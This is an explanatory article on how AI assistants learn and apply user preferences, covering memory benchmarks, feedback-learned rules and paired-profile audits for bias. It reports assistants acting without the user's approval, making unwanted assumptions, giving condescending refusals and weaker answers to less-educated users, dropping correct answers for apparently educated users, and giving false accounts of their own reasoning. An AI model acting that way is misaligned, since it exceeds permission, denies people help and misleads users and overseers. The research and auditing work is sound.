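Some of the preferences concern style, such as tone and length. Others come close to interpretive latitude. One, "task expansion", is either low or high. At low, the assistant acts only on what the user named and mentions at most one related concern, which is the middle course of fixing the indentation and pointing out the loop. At high, it also does something the user didn't name and labels it as an addition. Another preference covers which actions need approval, and a third covers whether the assistant should ask for missing information or make reasonable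 assumptions.

Ten of the preferences have two possible settings and four have three, so an assistant that guessed at random would be right

(10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3) / 14 ≈ 45.2%

of the time.

Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. In 94 of them the assistant works on a task and the user reacts to how it behaves. In the other five, something the assistant does has a bad consequence and the user changes one preference. A preference that never changes comes up in three sessions. A few clear corrections can be enough to learn a preference, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

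The simulated users are designed to react clearly. In one work session, the assistant texts a woman called Carla without asking, and the user replies that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first". The right setting for this user lets the assistant write drafts and update routine records on its own, but requires approval before it contacts anyone. The simulated users are not allowed to name a setting, or to state a preference unless the assistant's behaviour prompts it.

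After the last session, the assistant faces a new decision on each of the user's 28 settings. It can access the earlier conversations only through its memory. It must state its chosen setting before acting, so the researchers can distinguish a wrong choice from a correct choice that the assistant didn't follow. Li and colleagues ran these tests three times for every combination of four language models and four memory systems.

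### One objection, four memories

One case shows where memory fails. At work, the assistant sends User B, one of the simulated users, a reminder she hasn't asked for, and she objects. All four memory systems save the objection. Later, something relevant happens at work, and the assistant has to decide whether to contact her about it. The correct choice is to stay silent.

The assistant with a running file reads the whole file, including the objection, so it stays silent. The system that saved raw messages finds the old reminder but not the objection to it. Mem0 and a similar system called MemOS find only records of other events. With these last three systems, the assistant contacts User B again.

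In this case, the raw-message system may have done more harm than a system with no memory, because a record of a past reminder without the complaint that followed looks like a precedent for sending another.

This was a common failure. Li and colleagues had a language model examine what reached the assistant in a sample of final tests. A preference relevant to the decision reached it in only 7 of 334 cases with the three systems that search, compared with 60 of 111 with the file.

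The searches probably fail because they look for text that resembles the user's latest message. According to Li and colleagues, the same kinds of system answer most questions correctly in PERMA, a benchmark about what users like. Someone who asks for a restaurant mentions food, so the search finds her earlier remarks about food. But "clean up this function" mostly resembles other messages about functions, regardless of what the user said about how to handle them. An assistant could instead search for the decision it is about to make, such as whether this user wants unrequested repairs. MemPABench used each system's search in a standard way and didn't test this.

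### What the memories achieved

The table gives average results for the four models, as percentages. In the "Told the setting" comparison, the researchers gave the assistant the correct setting and its definition.

| Memory | Chose the right setting | Right at work and in personal life, where they differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Raw messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
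| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| Running file | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Told the setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Only the file clearly helped the assistant choose the right setting. With it, the assistant scored 9.6 points higher than with no memory (margin of error from 3.9 to 15.6 points), about a fifth of the gain from supplying the correct setting. The simulated users also rated the assistant higher on how well it met their preferences, at about 3.6 out of 5 with the file and about 3.3 without memory.

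The file helped most with preferences about what the assistant does, which matter most for latitude. Without memory, the assistant chose correctly on these 40.3% of the time, which is worse than random guessing (44.4%), so the models' usual habits were a poor guide to when these users wanted the assistant to act or ask. The file raised the score to 54.3%, but the assistant was still wrong nearly half the time. On preferences about how a reply reads, the file raised the score only from 56.6% to 62.9%.

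The benefit also ranged from about 4 points for one user to about 20 for another. The margin of error accounts for the choice of preferences but not the choice of users, so the average for four other users could easily fall outside it.

### When a preference spills into another context

The file's worst result is in the second column, which covers the 18 preferences that a user wanted handled differently at work and in personal life. The assistant got both settings right 14.4% of the time with the file and 21.8% without memory. That difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from 17.1 points worse to 1.4 points better.

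A more direct measure gives firmer evidence of harm. Li and colleagues counted how often the assistant used a setting in both contexts when it was correct in only one and the assistant wouldn't have chosen it without memory. This happened in 26.9% of cases with the file and 6.0% without memory, a difference well outside the margin of error.

For example, User B asks the assistant in a personal session to work on one task at a time. The file records this preference under a general heading. User B corrects the assistant in a later work session, but the file records the correction only as an exception for closely related items. User B then raises several topics at work and wants one organised reply covering them all, but the assistant takes them one at a time. Three of the four models made this mistake in every repetition of the test.

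A model without memory can get both contexts right by luck, for example if it is already more formal at work than at home. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time for a preference with two settings and 11% for one with three. None of the memory systems scored above that range.

An assistant might make the same mistake with the maintainer. If it has saved "do only what I name" in her file, it may apply this to a holiday booking and not check whether she needs a visa, though she would have wanted it to. It would do better to save the circumstances along with the correction, such as "in the invoicing code, while a colleague is changing it". But a model condensing months of conversation into a short file will tend to drop such details.

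Carrying a preference over to another context is sometimes right. In MemPABench, 38 of the 56 combinations of user and preference have the same setting in both contexts. If real people were that consistent, the per-user shift suggested earlier would often help with a new kind of task. But the proportion comes from the benchmark's design, and only surveys of real people can show how consistent they are.

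The file did help with preferences that changed. With it, the assistant was right both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory. A model without memory does badly here because it can't be right both times if it always makes the same choice. But random guessing would again succeed in 11% to 25% of cases, so 25.4% is still poor. With this kind of memory, an assistant would often get the maintainer's preference wrong either before or after her colleague finishes with the loop.

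### Knowing the setting and following it

When the researchers told the assistant the right setting, it chose that setting 99% of the time. This suggests that stating a preference works far better than leaving the assistant to infer it. The comparison favors explicit settings, though, because the assistant received only the relevant setting, exactly when it was needed. A user's standing instructions may contain thirty rules, some out of date, and the assistant must work out which one applies.

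An assistant may also fail to follow a setting it has chosen. A language model rated how well each reply matched the correct setting on a scale from 1 to 5. When the assistant had chosen correctly, 95% of replies scored at least 4 for 25 of the settings, but only 60% did for the other five.

Three of these five settings require the assistant to say less, whether by hiding its reasoning, being terse, or recommending a single option. The models tended to add more anyway. One model chose to hide its reasoning, then included a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

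The other two require the assistant to ask for missing information, either all at once or one item at a time. With these, the models mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions. This failure matters more for latitude, because a user who has explicitly asked for questions may still get guesses. Telling the assistant the right setting raised the share of correct choices for these five settings from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that scored at least 4 rose only from 24% to 59%.

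MemPABench helps the assistant follow the initiative setting it chooses, in ways that ordinary products may not. For example, if the assistant chooses a setting that requires approval, the benchmark's software holds back the action until the user agrees. Approval modes in coding tools work similarly, but software can't block a mistaken assumption as easily as it can block a command.

### When the history is already in the prompt

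*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark by the same team, produced more encouraging results. It gave each simulated user one of 31 preference settings, such as wanting the assistant to confirm every step. The users expressed these preferences only through their behavior during tasks such as managing files or booking travel. In one condition, the assistant received a sample of past conversation containing the user's reactions and an instruction to infer the user's preferences. In the other, it received neither.

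Four models took part, with 283 tests in each condition. Language models rated from 1 to 5 how well the assistant's behaviour matched the preference. The average rose from 3.28 to 3.88 when the assistant had the history, which the paper reports as an 18.5% improvement. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 32.2% and Kimi K2 by 4.1%. The assistants also completed their tasks slightly more accurately with the history.

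PrefIx tests an easier skill than MemPABench because the evidence is already in the prompt, so the assistant doesn't have to save a user's reactions and find them months later. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that models can learn something from a user's reactions when those reactions are in the prompt, and that much of the difficulty is in retrieving the right ones.

Li and colleagues found smaller gains for preferences about strategy and initiative than for preferences about transparency, such as how much of its work the assistant shows. MemPABench also found that preferences about actions were harder to choose correctly than preferences about replies. Learning a user's preferred style is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant has learned how much to do without asking.

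The experiment changed two things at once, the history and the instruction to look for preferences in it. It also didn't give any assistant another user's history, so part of the gain could come from seeing any example of a user reacting to an assistant.

The judges were the same four models the benchmark tested. Each was unreliable alone, but their average rating was fairly consistent. It also agreed reasonably well with the ratings of five volunteers who each read 20 conversations (a correlation of 0.75 for matching the preference).

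### Rules learned from feedback

Coco doesn't have to search for corrections, because its rules about when to help are always in its prompt. Shao and colleagues tested it on recordings of computer tasks. A language model decided at each moment whether one of four simulated users would want help, and Coco had to learn each user's preferences from earlier recordings and predict them in later ones. The test covers when to offer unrequested help but not how to interpret an instruction.

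The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the user wanted Coco's offers with how often Coco made an offer when the user wanted one. With the smallest of the three models tested, the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.48 after Coco learned its rules.

Coco also made more unwanted offers after learning. It offered help at 24.9% of the moments when the user didn't want it, up from 4.7%. Shao and colleagues point out that the untrained model almost never offered help, so it had few chances to be wrong. That is true, but a user trying to concentrate would still notice the increase.

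F1 doesn't count the times an assistant correctly stays silent, so it favours one that offers help often. We can measure this effect by calculating the score of an assistant that offers help at every moment, using the number of moments when each simulated user wanted it.

| Simulated user | Moments when help was wanted | F1 before learning | F1 with learned rules | F1 if always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
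| Eager to hand over work | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wants repetitive work automated | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Wants occasional drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Wants to learn | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

For three of the four users, the learned rules scored slightly worse than constant offers would have. The learned rules scored higher on average only because constant offers would have scored so badly with the fourth user, who wanted to learn. For that user, the assistant's learning made no difference to the score.

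Always helping the user who was eager to hand over work, and never helping the other three, would give the right decision in 81% of moments on average, compared with 78% for the learned rules. That would be a poor assistant for the three users who never got help, so counting correct decisions isn't enough either. But anyone claiming that an assistant has learned when a user wants help should compare it with the best constant setting for that user, as well as with the untrained assistant.

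Shao and colleagues also had ten people use Coco on their own computers for a week. They counted approved suggestions, rejected suggestions and requests for help that Coco hadn't anticipated. The F1 score from these counts rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people got no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six got some later in the week.

The participants were real people doing their own work, which makes the result more valuable than another simulation. However, no comparison group used a version of Coco that didn't learn. If people asked for help less often as the novelty wore off, Coco would have missed fewer requests and scored higher even if its suggestions hadn't improved.

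On one author's computer, Coco's rules about when to help became more specific over several days. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth, it had learned to help when the author was filling in a TODO and to stay silent when the author was scrolling through the whole document. By the seventh, it distinguished between writing new material, when the author welcomed help, and adding material the author had already checked.

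Because these rules depend on the situation, they might be wrongly applied to other situations less often than a general statement such as "likes help with TODOs". They are also in plain English, and Coco can organise them for the user to read. Several participants wanted to see more of what Coco had learned and have more control over it.

### Results that don't isolate learning

Some other systems learn from feedback, but their published results combine its effect with those of many other features. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *ProAgent*, an assistant for smart glasses that uses cameras, sound, movement and location to decide when to help, for example by showing the next bus time as the wearer reaches a stop. It also uses feedback to reduce interruptions and adapt to the wearer over time.

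ProAgent predicted when people needed help up to 27.7% more accurately than earlier systems, with 20.5% fewer false detections. In a study with 20 people, 85% said they would use it in daily life. But the systems differed in their sensors and ways of reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures how much the feedback contributed. A wearer might be happy with ProAgent because it recognises bus stops well, even if it learns nothing from their feedback.

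VitaBench 2.0, another benchmark from 2026, has assistants carry out tasks for users whose preferences change over time. Li and colleagues classify the preferences it tests as content preferences, such as which option a user would choose. An assistant could do well on these by remembering that a user likes window seats, without knowing whether she wants it to ask before buying the ticket.

### Simulated users and real mistakes

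The users in MemPABench are language models playing television characters, two from *The Big Bang Theory* and two from the American version of *The Office*. A language model read transcripts of the first three seasons and worked out how each character would want an assistant to behave. Li and colleagues then changed the names and places so that the assistant couldn't recognise the characters. This seems to have worked, because models that had a character's identity guessed 53.2% of the settings correctly, while models given the disguised profile guessed only 46.4%, about the same as chance.

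Characters with long transcripts are a sensible source of detailed, consistent people, but the transcripts don't settle every preference. Li and colleagues confirmed 53 of the 112 settings with high confidence, chose 25 themselves, and kept the other 34 after reviewing weaker evidence. One character's preference for short answers at work, for instance, rests on a single scene in which he cuts off a long explanation of a holiday.

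Characters in comedies also have more pronounced habits than most people. An assistant's default behaviour may suit them badly, which gives a memory system more room to improve on it. For more typical users, the default would be right more often, so a memory system would help less and could do more harm by applying a preference in the wrong place.

The simulated users always say what they like when the assistant behaves as they want, and object when it doesn't. Real users often say nothing, even about mistakes. A memory file that was right 59.2% of the time with clear reactions to learn from could do worse without them. But real users can say "always ask me first" before anything has gone wrong, which the simulated users couldn't.

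None of these benchmarks measures how much a wrong guess harms a real person. MemPABench counts a message sent without permission and an overly formal greeting as one mistake each. Suppose two assistants each make 100 decisions about whether to ask before acting, and each gets 60 right. The first makes all its mistakes by asking unnecessarily, and the second by acting without permission. Both are 60% accurate, but if acting without permission is three times as bad as asking unnecessarily, as in the earlier examples, the first has a total loss of 40 and the second 120.

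Researchers could weight the mistakes differently, but they would need a basis for the weights. They could measure how long people using an assistant on their own work take to find and undo each unwanted action, and compare this with the time those people spend answering unnecessary questions. A simulated user loses nothing when the assistant texts Carla too soon, but the maintainer's colleague might lose an afternoon to a repaired loop.

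## Audits: testing assistants whose reading depends on the user

A benchmark measures whether an assistant did what a particular user wanted. A company that personalises its assistant also has to find out which users get a different reading of the same request, and whether they should. Auditors can investigate this by keeping the request the same and changing who seems to have sent it.

In a paired-profile test, an auditor asks the assistant to "clean up this function" under two user profiles that differ in one trait. The function has the same faulty loop each time. One profile might mention ten years of Python experience and the other two weeks. The auditor repeats each version many times in fresh sessions and counts how often the assistant changes something the request didn't mention.

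An auditor should change only one trait at a time, or she won't know which one mattered. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) creates three variants of each invented person. One variant moves the person from Arizona to Texas, another makes the person older, and a third changes the person's gender. Race, education and political leaning stay the same.

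### Telling a profile effect from chance

Assistants often respond differently to the same request even when nothing else has changed. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) switched between passing and failing when the same model attempted them twice, even with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero.

The amount of chance variation also depends on the decision. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues of a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The figure was 2.2% for moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. An auditor therefore has to measure chance variation on the requests she is testing, by comparing repeated runs with the same profile. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) made this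 comparison after a new persona seemed to change the text an agent passed to its tools, and found the same kind of differences between runs without the new persona.

Counting how often two runs disagree can hide a real effect. Suppose the assistant repairs the loop in 20% of runs under one profile and 30% under the other. Two runs under the same profile disagree 32% of the time for the first profile and 42% for the second, an average of 37%. Two runs under different profiles disagree 38% of the time, which is almost the same, even though the second profile gets 50% more repairs. The auditor should compare the repair rates instead.

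To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, she needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

runs per profile, or 580 in total. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 runs per profile. She should spread the runs over many functions, using the same ones for both profiles, because 290 runs on one function say little about how the assistant would treat another.

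Smaller tests can suggest what to look for but can't confirm it. *Code Roulette* (2025) had simulated people with different programming experience describe the same tasks five times each, but gave ChatGPT and Claude only one description per person and task, so any difference in the resulting code could be due to chance.

### More profiles than anyone can test

MemPABench, the benchmark of learned preferences, has 14 preferences for each user. Ten have two settings and four have three, which makes 2¹⁰ × 3⁴ = 82,944 possible profiles. Testing each profile 290 times would take about 24 million runs for a single kind of request.

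An auditor could instead start from one profile and change one preference at a time, which takes only 15 profiles and about 4,350 runs. But if each of the 14 comparisons has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%, so she would need a stricter threshold and more runs.

This shortcut also misses effects that appear only when traits combine. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. The table shows how often Claude 3 Opus refused to answer.

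| User in the biography | More education | Less education |
|---|---|---|
| From the US | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| From another country | 3.8% | 10.9% |

An auditor who started from the educated American and changed one trait at a time would have found almost nothing.

Software testers handle this by choosing a few profiles that together include every pair of settings. Seven profiles are enough for 14 preferences with two settings each. If one profile gives a strange result, the auditor needs more tests to find which settings caused it. She should also test the combinations that many real users have, and those where a misreading would do the most harm.

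### Worse answers for some users

Most published audits measure accuracy or tone, not latitude. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,817 questions about science and common misconceptions. In one experiment, they gave the models pairs of user biographies that differed only in education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in that experiment, though it did worse on some questions for other less educated users.

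Claude's tone also changed. Its language was condescending, patronising or mocking in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users. It declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs because the question had nothing to do with fishing, old cars or life in his village.

The biographies were caricatures, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the results. Few people say they "didn't get much schoolin'" before asking about science. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current assistants behave.

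A model can also respond to how people write without knowing anything else about them. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. In some tests the texts had the same meaning. When a text was the only evidence in an imaginary trial, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if it was in African American English and 62.1% of the time if it was in standard American English.

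These models are no newer than GPT-4, and they were judging people rather than helping them, though estimating a user's expertise also involves judging a person. Training with human feedback improved what the models said about African Americans when the prompt named them, but had no clear effect on the prejudice against their dialect. Removing race from user profiles would therefore not remove the risk of this prejudice.

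Researchers have tested newer models for similar problems with different experiments. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy misspellings, but their answers reflected the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompt. Answers to the least fluent prompts were substantially worse overall. This also bears on latitude, because someone who asks in awkward English for a cover letter probably doesn't want an awkward letter, and an assistant that imitates the style of her prompt is reading it too literally.

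*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) found much smaller differences between groups when AI systems decided what customers should get after complaining about a financial company. Priest had language models rewrite 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Styles that suggested older, college-educated or wealthier writers got slightly more generous decisions, but the rates at which groups received money never differed by more than half a percentage point.

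Decisions were still somewhat arbitrary for individual customers. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In the one system where Priest broke down this variation, the writer's apparent background explained only about 1.6% of it. An audit that reported only the small gaps between groups would have missed these inconsistencies.

Priest also changed relevant facts, for example by adding a documented bank error. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to these changes than to style. An audit of latitude should similarly confirm that the assistant repairs the loop when someone asks, because finding no difference between profiles means little if the assistant never repairs it for anyone.

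In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) ran 30.7 million programs written by models to which they had assigned a gender, country or occupation. When they shuffled the labels, countries differed about as much as in the real data, so the differences between countries could be due to chance. These differences looked larger than those for gender or occupation because there were fewer programs for each country, which made the averages vary more. Occupation had a consistent but tiny effect on the form of the code, about a fifth of a line in the models that passed the most tests. The researchers assigned these identities to the model, not the user, so the study doesn't show how an assistant would treat a nurse or an engineer.

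### Giving way to people who seem to know better

Audits of how assistants respond to a user's apparent expertise come closer to testing latitude. A blog post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, describes a test of Llama 2, a 2023 model. The model correctly answered a simple arithmetic problem, then the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason.

The test changed the model's internal estimate of the user's education without changing the conversation. It used a method from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Chen, Wu and colleagues. They found patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to a user's age, gender, education and social class, and could strengthen or weaken each one. A change of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't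 explain the results.

| Model's estimate of the user | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% | 86% |
| More educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Less educated | 39% | 64% |

The right-hand column comes from a follow-up test, prompted by a commenter who thought an assistant should back down for a good programmer but not for a novice. The figures partly support this view. Assuming the model keeps its own answer whenever it rejects the user's, backing down as it did for educated users gives more correct answers than its usual behaviour when more than about 72% of those users' corrections are right. But with educated users, the model accepts almost any correction, right or wrong. For arithmetic, it would do better to check the sum regardless of who objects.

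This test measures deference and accuracy, but an assistant could make a similar mistake about scope. If an apparent expert says that a function's totals are correct, the assistant might stop mentioning its faulty loop, even though running the function would show whether the totals are correct.

An assistant may also tell experts less. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models about quitting smoking while posing as twelve different people. They counted how many of seven basic topics, such as nicotine replacement and withdrawal symptoms, each answer covered. Five of the models covered fewer topics for experts than for novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, averaging 2.74 topics for experts and 4.17 for novices. GPT-5.5 covered slightly more for experts.

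A user who asks "How do I quit smoking?" hasn't specified how much detail they want, so leaving out the basics is partly a choice about how to use that latitude. The omissions may reflect an assumption that experts already knew the basics. Yousefi and colleagues object that a lung specialist who secretly smokes may know that a drug exists but never have considered taking it. The people in their study also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. The researchers counted topics by searching for particular words, which doesn't measure how useful an answer was.

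A developer's system prompt can also mislead an assistant about its user. In a small exploratory test, DeepSeek v4 Pro had instructions to act as a friendly helper for young children. It identified the user as an adult with financial questions but kept explaining things as if to a child. In tests where the prompt misstated the user's skill, the model sometimes adapted, mostly when the user asked for simpler or more advanced information. Only seven scenarios with this model finished, each run once, which is too few to estimate how often either behaviour occurs.

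### Which differences users want

None of these audits counted unrequested changes to a user's work. The simulated users in *SWE-Journey* (2026), a coding benchmark, could help measure them. These users differ in expertise, in how much control they want and in how they check results. To isolate the effect of expertise, an auditor would vary only that trait and keep the request the same.

She would also have to decide beforehand which differences are acceptable. A reasonable set of expectations for unrequested changes would be:

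| Trait the auditor changes | Difference she should expect |
|---|---|
| The user's own setting, such as "formatting only" | Large, and in the direction the user chose |
| Past corrections on the same kind of task | Some, in line with the corrections |
| Job title or claimed experience | None until the user confirms a preference |
| Dialect, spelling or a second language | None |

If the maintainer has chosen "formatting only" and the assistant still repairs loops as often as it did before she chose it, it has failed, even though it treats everyone equally. Her job title, like other signs of expertise, doesn't show which changes she wants.

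Some differences are harder to classify. Yousefi and colleagues found that every model they tested mentioned prescription drugs for quitting smoking less often to teenagers than to adults. US regulators haven't approved these drugs for adolescents, so an assistant has good reason not to recommend them. It could still mention them and explain why they aren't a first choice for a 16-year-old.

Using the same method for everyone can also be unfair if it makes more mistakes about some groups. Chen and colleagues compared their model's guesses about age, gender and education with what 19 people reported about themselves. After six messages, 78% of the guesses were right, but accuracy averaged over whole conversations was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

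In the earlier two-user example, adapting to a guess about the user was better than reading literally only if the guess was wrong less than 25% of the time. If the assistant guessed expertise as accurately as the guesses in this study, the average loss would be about 0.66 for men and 0.80 for women, compared with 0.6 for a literal reading. The study was small and didn't measure expertise, but it shows why auditors should report error rates for each group as well as overall.

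### Letting users see and change their profile

Chen and colleagues turned their method into TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard beside the conversation. The dashboard shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, with a confidence percentage for each. The user can correct an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

These corrections changed the answers, sometimes unexpectedly. When the researchers set social class to low and asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot said there were no direct flights, although it had previously suggested some. One participant who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary after making the same change. Nearly half the participants found biased answers by experimenting with the controls.

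The dashboard also helped people understand answers that didn't suit them. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had taken him for a woman. He would have been happy with conventional suggestions for men, so removing every effect of gender wouldn't have given him what he wanted.

Participants strongly agreed that they wanted to see the model's guesses about them (6.1 out of 7) and use the controls (6.0). But five found seeing the guesses uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. One woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad. Most participants were students or researchers, and many had doctorates, so other people might react differently.

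A dashboard showing how freely the assistant interprets instructions could include the entry "usually wants formatting changes only", which the maintainer could correct without revealing anything sensitive. The beginner would have more trouble judging whether an entry about him was right. The TalkTuner study tested whether people liked the dashboard and what they discovered with it, but not whether it reduced unwanted changes.

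### Logs, fixed versions and a neutral switch

A visible profile doesn't show which entry changed a particular edit. An assistant could log the entries it had when it read each request. Asking the assistant for its reason afterwards is less reliable because, as Chen and colleagues point out, language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own answers.

A developer can test an entry by running the same request about 30 times with it and 30 times without it. This would usually be enough to detect a large effect, such as a rise in loop repairs from 20% to 55%. Sixty runs are practical for investigating a complaint, but too many for every edit.

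The user's profile must stay the same during an audit. If the assistant updates it after each session, an audit done in March may not describe the system in April. Developers can save numbered versions of the profile together with the model and system prompt, and let users restore an earlier version when a new one causes problems.

Developers can also prevent a profile from affecting decisions it shouldn't. *Persona-Execution Separation* describes an agent whose persona settings are separate from the part that carries out approved procedures. In a comparison with the same input, changing the persona didn't change the agent's tools or approval steps. An assistant built this way could adapt its explanations to the maintainer without changing which actions need her consent.

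A neutral switch would make the assistant ignore the user's profile. An auditor could use it as the baseline for a paired test, and a user who got a surprising edit could see what the assistant would have done without her profile. But the switch wouldn't hide her dialect or how fluent her English is, because both show in the request.

Priest tried to reduce the influence of writing style by having a language model rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before the decision. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between social classes by 87%, and the model remained about as sensitive to the facts. With another system, the rewriting reversed two of the gaps. It also didn't make individual decisions more stable.

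Rewriting instructions would be riskier than rewriting complaints. A complaint can be reworded without changing its facts, but a model that turned "just tidy this up" into "improve this function" would remove the limit the maintainer had set.

Yousefi and colleagues tried something less drastic, a system prompt that required certain medical facts in every relevant answer but let the tone and vocabulary vary. With this prompt, all six models had a smaller gap between age groups in how often they named prescription drugs. The gap between experts and novices shrank in only three of the five models that had told experts less. Grok 4.3 also covered fewer topics overall, falling from 6.14 to 5.53 out of 7 on the questions that didn't involve pregnancy.

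For a coding assistant, the equivalent minimum would be to mention the faulty loop to every user. The beginner would then learn about it even if his profile mistakenly listed him as an expert.
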